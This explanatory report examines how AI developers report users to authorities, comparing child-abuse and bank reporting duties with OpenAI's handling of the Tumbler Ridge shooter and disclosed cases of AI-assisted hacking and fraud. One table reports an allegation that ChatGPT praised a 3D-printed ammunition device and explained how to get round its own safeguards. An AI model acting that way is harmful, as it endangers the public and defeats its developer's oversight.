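If a chatbot is a hosting service, Article 18 already requires its developer to report a user in Germany whom it suspects of planning a murder. Otherwise, the article leaves the decision to the developer. The companies that had sent direct reports to the BKA by the end of 2024 included Facebook and a cat forum, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The two AI developers may have thought that the article didn't apply to them, found nothing to report or sent their reports elsewhere.

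## Child abuse material and money laundering: duties that produce millions of reports

Two American duties to report customers have produced far more reports than the European one. Online services sent NCMEC about 21.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects financial institutions' reports of suspicious transactions, received 4.8 million in the year to September 2025. These are the strongest counterexamples to the idea that firms would rather stay silent, though the firms mostly report other people's wrongdoing and so have less to lose than a hacked company.

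### A duty to report but not to search

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online service must report child abuse material to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of the material. The service can choose whether to report an offence that somebody is only planning.

U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, extended the duty to report to child sex trafficking and online enticement, or using the internet to draw a child into sexual acts. For services with at least 100 million monthly users, it raised the maximum fine from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure to report, and from $300,000 to $1 million for each later one. The maximums for smaller services are now $600,000 and $850,000. The fines apply only to services that "knowingly and willfully" fail to report,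 according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. Another provision shields services from most lawsuits and criminal charges over reporting child abuse material. They need this protection because possessing or sending the material is normally a crime.

The law does not require services to search for any of this. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) explains that a duty to search would probably backfire. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from unreasonable searches, which usually means searches without a warrant. It doesn't bind a company that chooses to search its own servers. But if a law forced the company to search, the company would be acting as the government's agent, and a court could throw out whatever it found. Defendants have argued that services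 already act as government agents, but courts have repeatedly rejected this, partly because the law expressly imposes no duty to search and partly because companies have their own business reasons for removing such material.

The millions of reports therefore come from searches that companies chose to make. Facebook sent 17.8 million reports in 2023 and Apple sent 267, although both had the same legal duty and faced the same fines. Their products differ, so Apple may have had less to find, but a gap that large probably also reflects how hard each company looked.

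### From an upload to a local detective

Suppose a user in Ohio uploads a known abuse image to a chatbot. The developer's software converts the file into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and finds the same code on a list of known abuse images. NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million of these codes with 78 services by the end of 2025. The developer then sends NCMEC a form with the file, the time of the upload, and the user's account details and internet address. The developer can tick a box on the form to show that an employee has viewed the file.

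NCMEC uses the internet address to locate the user. It sends many reports about users in the United States to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. Reports about users abroad, which made up 77% of the 2025 total, go to foreign police. The task force in Ohio reviews each report, then investigates it, passes it to local police or drops it. A detective who takes the case may need several subpoenas or search warrants just to identify the user.

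The box about viewing the file affects how fast the police can work. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is part of the government or acts for it. Another held in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company had viewed. Automating reports spares a company's employees some horrible images, but investigators may then have to wait for a warrant before they can open the files.

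Estimates suggest that 5% to 7.6% of task forces' reports lead to an arrest. One task force officer told Grossman and colleagues that 3.8% of the 2022 reports in his state led to the rescue of a child or contact with one who was being blackmailed with sexual images. The arrest rate is a poor measure of how many reports are wrong, because hundreds may concern the same offender.

### OpenAI's counts

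OpenAI's reports to NCMEC have risen very quickly. The early 2024 figures below come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), and the later ones come from OpenAI (2025) and its transparency page.

| First half of | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

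Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, the number of reports OpenAI filed rose 79-fold, but the amount of content in them rose only 23-fold. If OpenAI had still averaged 3.4 pieces of content per report, as it did in early 2024, it would have filed about 21,700 reports in early 2025 instead of 75,027. Some of the increase may reflect a change in how OpenAI filed reports. The following year, both numbers rose by about 69%.

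ChatGPT also gained many users over this period, more of OpenAI's products accepted image uploads, and the company got better at detecting and reviewing cases. OpenAI's published totals don't show how much each change contributed. Better detection would raise the count even if no more users were breaking the law.

The number of reports also differs from the number of offenders. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that it sends supplementary reports on the worst cases. One person who uploads 50 images could therefore account for 50 reports.

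### Other AI developers

Amazon (2026) told the US Senate that it made 1,098,047 reports in 2025 after scanning public web data it planned to use for training AI models. Its AI division made 30,759 in 2024. After its staff checked the 2025 reports, Amazon confirmed only 4,376 of them, about one in 251, as child abuse material and retracted the rest.

These reports concerned files on the public web, not anything Amazon's users had done. They contained no location or suspect, so the police could not act on any of them. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had deliberately designed the system not to keep information about the content or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

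Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, describes how badly the public misread the reports. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it about 380,000 times in the first half of 2025. Press coverage treated the total as a count of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon later said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches to avoid missing anything.

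X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025. More than 90% were unusable at first because they included too little information about the user, and X.AI later resubmitted all of them with more detail. Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, filed 2,838 reports, none with a usable location. Most reports from Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, also didn't show where the offence took place.

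Other online services report just as unevenly. More than 2,000 have registered with the CyberTipline, but only a little over 300 filed a report in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of the total.

### Too many reports, or too little in them

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people for their 2024 study, including police officers, prosecutors, and staff at NCMEC and online platforms. The number of reports overwhelmed officers, but their harder problem was deciding which to investigate first. Two reports could look the same, each describing one person uploading one image, even if one led nowhere and the other led to a child whom the uploader was still abusing.

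Platforms made this worse by leaving fields blank and by failing to label illegal images that people had shared as jokes or in outrage. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024), a summary of the study, adds that some executives were unwilling to spend engineers' time on the form. NCMEC also hesitated to put advice in writing, for fear that telling companies what to look for would make them government agents.

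Congress addressed a few of these problems within weeks through the REPORT Act. Services previously had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time an investigator asked for it. The Act requires them to keep it for a year. It also limits the liability of contractors that store such material for NCMEC, which makes it easier for NCMEC to use outside technology.

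The same act provides some of the best evidence that a legal duty increases reporting. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when reporting was voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year it was compulsory, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Trafficking is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years. However, fines rose and NCMEC issued guidelines at about the same time, so the duty may not account for the whole increase.

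Many of the new reports were poor. Meta sent nearly 1.2 million reports of enticement and trafficking in 2025, and NCMEC found that the police could not pursue many of them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they contained too little information. American law largely lets companies decide what to include in a report, so a company can avoid the fine by sending one that is of no use to anyone.

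Publicity seems to have improved the reports, although the law had not. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley began an inquiry into eight companies that had sent 81% of the previous year's reports. By August NCMEC considered the reports of all eight "significantly improved", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has a person confirm each match from the public web before reporting it. X.AI includes location information in most reports and, where relevant, the prompt a user typed to generate an image. NCMEC's judgement is some evidence of improvement because it had criticised the same companies in the spring, but it did not publish a new rate of usable reports.

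### What banks must report

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report about transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve money laundering or another crime. It must also report transactions that seem designed to evade the reporting rules or that have no apparent lawful purpose.

Under the "reason to suspect" standard, the government can penalise a bank for missing signs that it should have noticed. Banks must therefore monitor their customers' transactions, which Congress does not require of online services. The constitutional obstacle is smaller for banks because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no Fourth Amendment claim to privacy in their bank's records.

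Federal law gives banks a broad safe harbour, so a wrongly reported customer generally can't win damages from the bank or the employee who filed the report. The law also forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report, which stops launderers from moving their money before investigators arrive and spares the bank complaints from angry customers.

Failing to report can be very expensive. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the year to September 2025, in cases against a bank, a cash-transport company and a casino. In the earlier cost rule, a bank has a small C and a very large F, so it usually has good reason to report. Suspicious activity reports have grown from 4.3 million to 4.8 million a year in three years. As on the CyberTipline, a few large institutions file a big share of the reports. The top ten filed about 45% in the 2024 fiscal year, according to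 FinCEN (2025).

### How large fines can bury the important reports

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled what happens when a government fines banks for missed cases but never for false alarms. In the model, a bank checks each transfer and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. Investigators learn only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the transfer looked, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows.

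Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its software flags 90 of those 100 and 990 of the 9,900 legal transfers. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, it files 1,080 reports, and 90 of them (8.3%) concern real laundering. The 8,920 transfers it doesn't report include the other ten laundering cases.

The bank may still worry about those ten. The earlier cost rule applies here too, leaving aside losses from exposure, but an unreported transfer can bring a fine only if it really is money laundering. If p is the chance of that, the bank will report even unflagged transfers when:

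C < p × q × F

Here p is 10 ÷ 8,920, or about 0.11%. If a report costs $50 and investigators uncover 10% of unreported laundering, reporting every transfer costs the bank less on average once the fine exceeds about $446,000. The bank then files 10,000 reports, of which 1% concern laundering. That is the same as the share of laundering among all its transfers, so the reports don't help investigators decide where to look.

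A very small fine doesn't work either. If checking costs $5 per transfer, the bank spends $50,000 on checks and $54,000 on its 1,080 reports. In return, it avoids fines in about nine (10%) of the 90 cases it reports. The fine must therefore exceed about $11,600, or the bank will save money by not checking. If the fine is between $11,600 and $446,000, the bank checks every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones.

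Changing the other numbers gives some odd results. If investigators work twice as hard and uncover 20% of unreported laundering, the upper limit falls to $223,000. Takáts concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the police will already be investigating those crimes harder. The model also supports charging banks for each report, which makes them more selective. A $50 fee would double the cost of filing and raise the upper limit to about $892,000.

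Automation has the opposite effect. If software cuts the cost of a report from $50 to five cents, a fine of only about $446 is enough to make the bank report everything. Amazon's million reports look like an example of this, since each cost almost nothing to file and contained very little information. Fear of a fine explains less of Amazon's behaviour, because the child abuse law punishes companies only when they knowingly fail to report.

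### Does the model fit what banks do?

American data from the years before the paper are consistent with the model. Banks and other depository institutions increased their annual filings by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Fines also rose steeply, yet federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

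The complaint is better evidence than the drop in prosecutions, which could have had other causes. For example, terrorism became a new priority for federal investigators after the attacks of September 2001.

In Italy, by contrast, official inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This finding comes from *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which compared reports before and after inspections with the trend at other banks. Italian banks may have been below the point at which more pressure becomes harmful. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) offers a more complicated theory, in which a system that makes fewer mistakes may also deter less crime.

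American investigators use the reports. Of the cases that the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service opened in the 2025 fiscal year, 88.6% had at least one financial filing about the main suspect. That figure includes routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000, of which FinCEN received 21.5 million, so some suspects would have had a filing anyway. The share of investigations that began with a filing, usually a suspicious activity report, was 11.7%, which is a better measure of the reports' value as tips.

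Most of the value therefore seems to come from searching old reports about people investigators already suspect. Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data that year. A useless report does little harm in a searchable archive, apart from intruding on an innocent customer. It does more harm at a child abuse task force, where an officer has to review each report to see whether a child is in danger.

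### What a threat or a hacking request lacks

A developer whose user threatens a neighbour or asks for help breaking into a network has little of what makes these two duties work.

| | Child abuse material | Suspicious transactions | Threat or hacking request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Mostly illegal images, many already on a list | Transactions of $5,000 or more that look criminal or have no clear purpose | Words that may also come from a novelist or a security tester |
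| Recipient | NCMEC | FinCEN | The police force or agency that the developer chooses |
| Legal protection | Broad safe harbour | Broad safe harbour and a ban on telling the customer | Narrower and less certain |
| Penalty for silence | Up to $1 million per knowing failure | Large civil penalties | None under these two duties |
| Routine tools | Lists of known files and a standard form | Monitoring software and a standard form | Software that flags conversations, but no list of known threats |

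Platforms have less legal protection for reporting hacking than for reporting violence. Grossman and colleagues explain that the Stored Communications Act generally forbids platforms from voluntarily disclosing the contents of users' communications, with an exception for reports to NCMEC. Another exception covers emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury, which could include a threat to kill but would rarely include a request for malicious code. It is unclear whether the act applies to a conversation between a user and a company's own model.

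OpenAI reports child abuse material far more often than it refers cases to the police, partly because the material is much easier to report. It averaged about 63,000 CyberTipline reports a quarter in the first half of 2026, compared with a little over 200 police referrals in the third quarter. The counts measure different things, and illegal images may be far more common than credible threats. But OpenAI also has to judge each threat without a list to check it against.

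A precise definition isn't essential, though. Officials deliberately left "suspicious" vague for banks, and banks still file millions of reports because the penalties for failing to report are large and the safe harbour is broad. A similar duty on AI developers would probably produce many reports about threats. Most would concern people who meant no harm, but the police could not archive them until a name came up in an investigation, because a real threat may need a response the same day.

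## Threats of violence typed into chatbots

OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence, and in June 2025 the company banned the user but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 that user, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. Much of what the public knows about how AI developers handle threats has come out since then, because OpenAI had to explain its referral threshold, the test it uses to decide whether to report a case to the police.

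### From the ban to the shooting

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, sent by its vice president of global policy 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). Software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

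After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. A ban without a referral can therefore let a user continue under a clean record, where the reviewers who knew about the earlier conversations no longer see the new ones.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

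### Who decided not to call

OpenAI, journalists and the people suing the company agree on the ban and the missing referral, but not on much else.

| | What OpenAI has said | What others report or allege |
|---|---|---|
| The review in June 2025 | Reviewers considered a referral | Two reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (plaintiffs) |
| The decision | The case did not meet the threshold | Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team (British Columbia's lawsuit) |
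| The second account | Its detection system missed it | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had already banned for violent misuse (British Columbia's lawsuit) |
| ChatGPT's replies | OpenAI asked the court to keep them sealed | ChatGPT praised a 3D-printed ammunition device and explained how to get round its own safeguards (*Mother Jones*) |

McIntyre (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim about the two reviewers in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The claim that Altman personally overruled the staff has less support. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, the lawsuit relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The lawsuit and the newspaper are therefore not independent sources. In the letter, O'Leary neither confirms nor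 denies that anyone at OpenAI disagreed.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If the reviewers saw no imminent plan, the threshold was too high or they misjudged the case. If they wanted to call the police and executives refused, a lower threshold might not have helped unless the reviewers could also call without executives' approval.

The chat logs may show how alarming the conversations were. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), British Columbia asked for the logs and OpenAI refused. On December 8, a California judge ordered their release, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. But the shooter used two accounts over many months, and a conversation from January 2026, however damning, would not show what the reviewers could have known in June 2025.

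### How soon is imminent?

OpenAI has not said which part of "credible and imminent" the case failed to meet. The shooting came about eight months after the review, so few people would have called it imminent in June 2025, even if the user had described that exact attack.

OpenAI made its criteria "more flexible", O'Leary wrote, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Reviewers had presumably looked for those details before, so a user who wrote at length about shooting people but never named a school or a date would have given them little to act on.

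The letter defends a high threshold mainly on privacy grounds. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and says it must protect the vast majority who use its products responsibly. A mistaken referral can also do direct harm, for example by bringing armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a story or already in a mental health crisis.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 accounts with alarming talk of violence, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule that requires a target, a means and a time produces 20 referrals, four of them about future attackers. A looser rule produces 200 referrals, eight of them about future attackers. That is four more attackers identified and 176 more mistaken referrals, or 44 for each additional attacker.

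Forty-four unnecessary visits might be justified to prevent a school shooting if the officers only talk to people and leave. The visits do much more harm if they end in weeks of detention. The best threshold therefore depends partly on how the police treat a referral, which the developer can't control and may not find out.

### What OpenAI changed

In the February letter, OpenAI promised to keep refining its referral criteria, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, and point distressed users to local help. It also promised to get better at recognising banned users who return and to periodically review the sensitivity of its automated detection. The direct contacts could save time because a warning would not have to pass through several agencies as it did in the Brazilian case.

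O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account from June 2025 "if it were discovered today". That is an easy claim to make after a massacre, but she also wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which appears to mean before the shooting. If the criteria were already loose enough by then, OpenAI had a record of an account it would have reported to the police under the new criteria, but did not recheck it. The letter does not promise to recheck old bans for violence whenever the threshold falls. That would be an obvious remedy, and it should take fairly little work because the reviewers have already done the hardest part of the sorting.

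Under the policy that OpenAI published on 28 April 2026, software looks for warning signs, including patterns that emerge only over a long conversation or several conversations. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

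The policy still uses the word "imminent", but it refers to imminent "risk", whereas the letter referred to imminent "planning" in June 2025. A person can be a risk to others without having a plan. Neither document includes the criteria that reviewers use, so the difference could be important or an accident of wording.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, provided they have linked their own account to the teenager's, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A parent may know whether the teenager has access to a gun, and is less frightening than a police officer. But the alerts don't cover adults, or teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's.

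In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If this happens several times, the company may pause the account. Ending the conversation stops the chatbot from encouraging the user, but it may also leave reviewers with less evidence, such as the name of a target the user would have typed in the next message.

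### More than 200 referrals

In the same announcement, OpenAI gave its first figure for police referrals over violence, which was more than 200 between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users.

OpenAI gave no total or earlier quarter for comparison and, as Rijo notes, didn't say which countries and agencies received the referrals or how many concerned a threat to a specific person. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as evidence, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. OpenAI picked these two cases itself, so they can't show how the other 200 or so referrals turned out.

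Police seem to contact OpenAI in emergencies much less often than it contacts them. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter. The periods compared are different, and police also make many ordinary requests. Still, the gap makes sense, because police can't ask about a threat that only the developer has seen.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Because the first report's coverage starts in July, it may contain nothing from before Tumbler Ridge, in which case readers could not use it to tell how much OpenAI's behaviour has changed.

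AI companies would be reluctant to publish how many users they reviewed for violence, did not refer to the police, and later learned had attacked someone, but that number would be especially useful. Tumbler Ridge is one such case. If OpenAI knows of no others, that would be a good defence of its threshold for referral.

### Arrests in Florida and Brazil

Anthropic's known referral in the autumn of 2026 followed much the same steps as OpenAI's. According to Wilkins, who cites the local broadcaster WINK News, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. They arrested her, and she faces a felony charge of making a written threat of violence.

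The charge concerns what she typed, so a conviction would not show that Anthropic had prevented a shooting. Her case also raises the question of whether a message written privately is a threat. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary", and she apparently did not know that Anthropic's employees could read it. People usually make threats to frighten someone, which is hard to do with a message they believe the target will not see. Still, someone who confides a real plan to a diary may be more dangerous than someone who makes an empty threat in public.

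The Brazilian case is even harder to judge. OpenAI presents it as a success, and if the farmer meant what police say he wrote, the referral may have saved his eight-year-old son. But prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September, and he left custody under an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt. If the lawyer is right, the farmer lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son over nonsense he typed to a chatbot.

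The boy's survival does not show whether the threat was serious, because he would have survived in either case. When the police intervene early, a would-be killer and a harmless user can look alike afterwards, unless investigators find evidence outside the conversation, such as a weapon or a purchase of poison. An attack by someone who was never reported, however, is impossible to overlook. Developers will therefore hear far more about the referrals they failed to make than about the ones they should not have made, and will likely lower their thresholds for reporting over time.

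### When American law lets a developer call the police

If the US Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, a developer reporting a threat to the police has to rely on the Act's emergency exception. The exception applies only if the developer believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

A message from a user who is loading a gun and naming a neighbour would easily qualify. A user who has talked about gun violence for weeks without mentioning a date is a much less certain case. If the Act covers ChatGPT, a developer has a legal reason, as well as a privacy reason, to wait for an imminent threat before reporting a user. O'Leary's letter doesn't give this legal reason as OpenAI's, though it may have influenced how the company's lawyers thought about the threshold.

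Whether the Act applies to chatbots became an issue in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits when OpenAI cited it as a reason to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she found the same for the second account. These findings are narrower than a ruling that the Act does not apply, and another company could argue the point better in another court.

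There are reasonable arguments for and against applying the Act to ChatGPT. Congress passed it in 1986 for services that carry or store people's messages, and a ChatGPT user is writing to the company's own model, so there is no other person whose correspondence needs protection. But like an email service, ChatGPT stores conversations that many users regard as private.

OpenAI's position in court could make its referral policy harder to carry out. If judges agreed that the Act protects ChatGPT conversations, the company would have more trouble referring users whose threats fall short of an emergency. If the Act doesn't apply, developers can report such users without breaking it, and their customers will have to rely on other privacy laws and the developers' promises.

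### Did OpenAI have to warn anyone?

The Act covers when a company is allowed to disclose information, but the lawsuits concern whether OpenAI was required to. British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, and by November OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss 41 suits over the shooting. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied the duty at the centre of the province's case to an AI company.

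*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision, requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in a shooting, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

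OpenAI's reply is correct but does not settle the question, because the plaintiffs are asking the court to extend the duty beyond therapists. A better objection is that a therapist knows each patient and is trained to judge who is dangerous, whereas OpenAI sees short extracts from the lives of hundreds of millions of strangers. Extending the duty from threats against a particular person to general talk of violence with no named target would also be a further step. The plaintiffs can answer that they are not asking OpenAI to watch everyone. Its employees had read these conversations, and two allegedly considered the threat credible. A duty limited to such cases would cover a tiny share of users.

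Such a duty would give developers a reason to read fewer conversations, as the EU's reporting duty does for hosting services. The province also claims "negligent undertaking", alleging that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. A developer could avoid this claim by never promising to look for threats. If both claims succeed, careful companies will be easier to sue than careless ones unless a legislature also sets a minimum standard for detection.

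OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. That argument fits the claims about ChatGPT's replies, such as the allegation that its design validated users and did not reliably refuse dangerous requests. It fits less well with the claim that OpenAI failed to call the police, because that claim concerns the company's silence rather than anything the chatbot wrote.

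A court that found a duty to warn would still have to decide whether a warning would have changed the outcome. The province states in its complaint that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police "could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, pointing out that they also involve local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. If OpenAI can show that the police already had reason to worry about the shooter and had not prevented the attack, it could argue that another warning would have made no difference.

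Where the families sue may affect the outcome as much as the legal theory. They want to sue in California, where they say nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked. They argue that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some of them with very little compensation. A settlement looked possible for a time, but the province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The December ruling on the logs did not decide liability.

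### Did referrals rise, and why?

OpenAI probably refers more users to the police than it did in 2025, but it has published only one figure, which isn't enough to show an increase. The best evidence is indirect. The company loosened its criteria for referrals and says it would now refer a user it previously only banned. If the number of alarming conversations stayed the same, that change alone should have produced more referrals.

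New law is the least likely of the four usual explanations. The others are lawsuits, publicity and better detection. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act had already covered hosting services for well over a year before the June 2025 review, and it is still unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

The timing of the lawsuits limits how much they could have affected OpenAI's referrals. Seven families sued in April 2026, early enough to affect the 200 referrals made from July to September. The 30 suits of 2 September and the province's suit of 21 September came when most of that quarter was over. OpenAI also seems to have started loosening its referral criteria before any of these suits. Its April policy appeared only one day before Stacey's family sued, but it had been promising changes since February.

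Lawsuits could have a much larger effect in future. Silence about a threat costs a developer little unless the user goes on to attack someone. Let p be the chance of that, and assume that the silence always comes to light after an attack. With C, F and L as in the earlier cost rule, a developer that cared only about cost would refer the user when:

C < p × (F + L)

Suppose a referral costs a developer $10,000 in staff time and lost customers, there is no fine for failing to report, and being found to have stayed silent about a user who then attacks someone costs $10 million. The developer would refer anyone with more than a one in 1,000 chance of attacking. If juries raised the cost of silence to $100 million, the threshold would fall to one in 10,000, far below what a reviewer could honestly call a credible threat. The police would then receive many weak reports, as Takáts' model predicts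 when banks face heavy fines.

Privacy lawsuits, by contrast, discourage reporting. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. If they win, human review will become more expensive, and so will every referral that depends on it.

Publicity is a better-supported explanation, at least for some of the changes. O'Leary's letter came two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers and promises direct police contacts at their request. It also says the meeting made clear that Canadians expected "continued concrete action". The meeting can't explain why OpenAI had already loosened its criteria, although the company may have been responding to earlier bad press.

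Anthropic's referral is slight evidence that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are not the only reason AI developers report threats, because those suits name OpenAI and not Anthropic. Wilkins suggests that Anthropic wanted to avoid a similar disaster, which is plausible, but one referral can't show whether the company has changed its behaviour.

Better detection could raise the number of referrals even if OpenAI were no more willing to call the police. OpenAI says it has improved its ability to spot warning signs across long conversations, so more cases should now reach its reviewers. To tell whether a rise came from better detection or a lower threshold for referral, one would need to know how many cases OpenAI fully investigated. If investigations rose from 250 to 1,000 a quarter and referrals from 50 to 200, OpenAI would still be referring one case in five, and better detection would explain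 the rise. If it investigated 1,000 cases in both quarters, the same rise in referrals would come from a lower threshold or from more dangerous users. OpenAI must already have these counts and could publish them in the report due in early 2027.

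## Hacking and fraud done with AI models

OpenAI's rule on police referrals, in the 2025 version that Al-Sibai quoted, covers only "serious physical harm to others". It therefore excludes most people who use a chatbot to hack a company or defraud a stranger, because they do not threaten anyone's life. Developers may still tell the police about hackers and fraudsters, but the public learns of these referrals mainly from threat reports, in which a developer describes some cases of misuse and how it responded.

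### Four disclosed cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers intrusions that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) includes the case of a criminal group that planned to exploit a software flaw on a mass scale.

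| | Extortion | Espionage | Scam network | Planned mass attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations | About 30 organisations, with a handful of successful break-ins | Possibly hundreds of people | Users of a popular administration tool |
| Detected | June 2025, by a later account | Mid-September 2025 | Early to mid-2026 | Date not given |
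| Action | Banned the accounts | Banned accounts during a ten-day investigation | Banned the accounts | Worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan |
| Who was told | "Key partners" and "relevant authorities" | Authorities, industry partners and, "as appropriate", the organisations affected | Industry partners and "relevant authorities" | The tool's maker |
| Published | August 2025 | November 2025 | 31 July 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
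| Not published | Names of the suspect, victims and agencies | Names of the hackers, victims and agencies | Names of the scammers, victims and agencies | Names of the criminals, the tool and its maker |

Anthropic gave two accounts of whom it told about the extortion. Its full report mentions giving "key partners" technical indicators, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that help others recognise an attacker. Its shorter summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), mentions "relevant authorities" instead. Both may be true, but neither mentions contacting the victims, who included healthcare providers and emergency services. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

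The detection date is also uncertain. In November Anthropic said it had discovered the extortion in June, but its August report referred to organisations affected "in just the last month".

Anthropic made the espionage case public about two months after detecting it. It had told the authorities and at least some of the affected organisations well before then. China denied any involvement, according to The Express Tribune.

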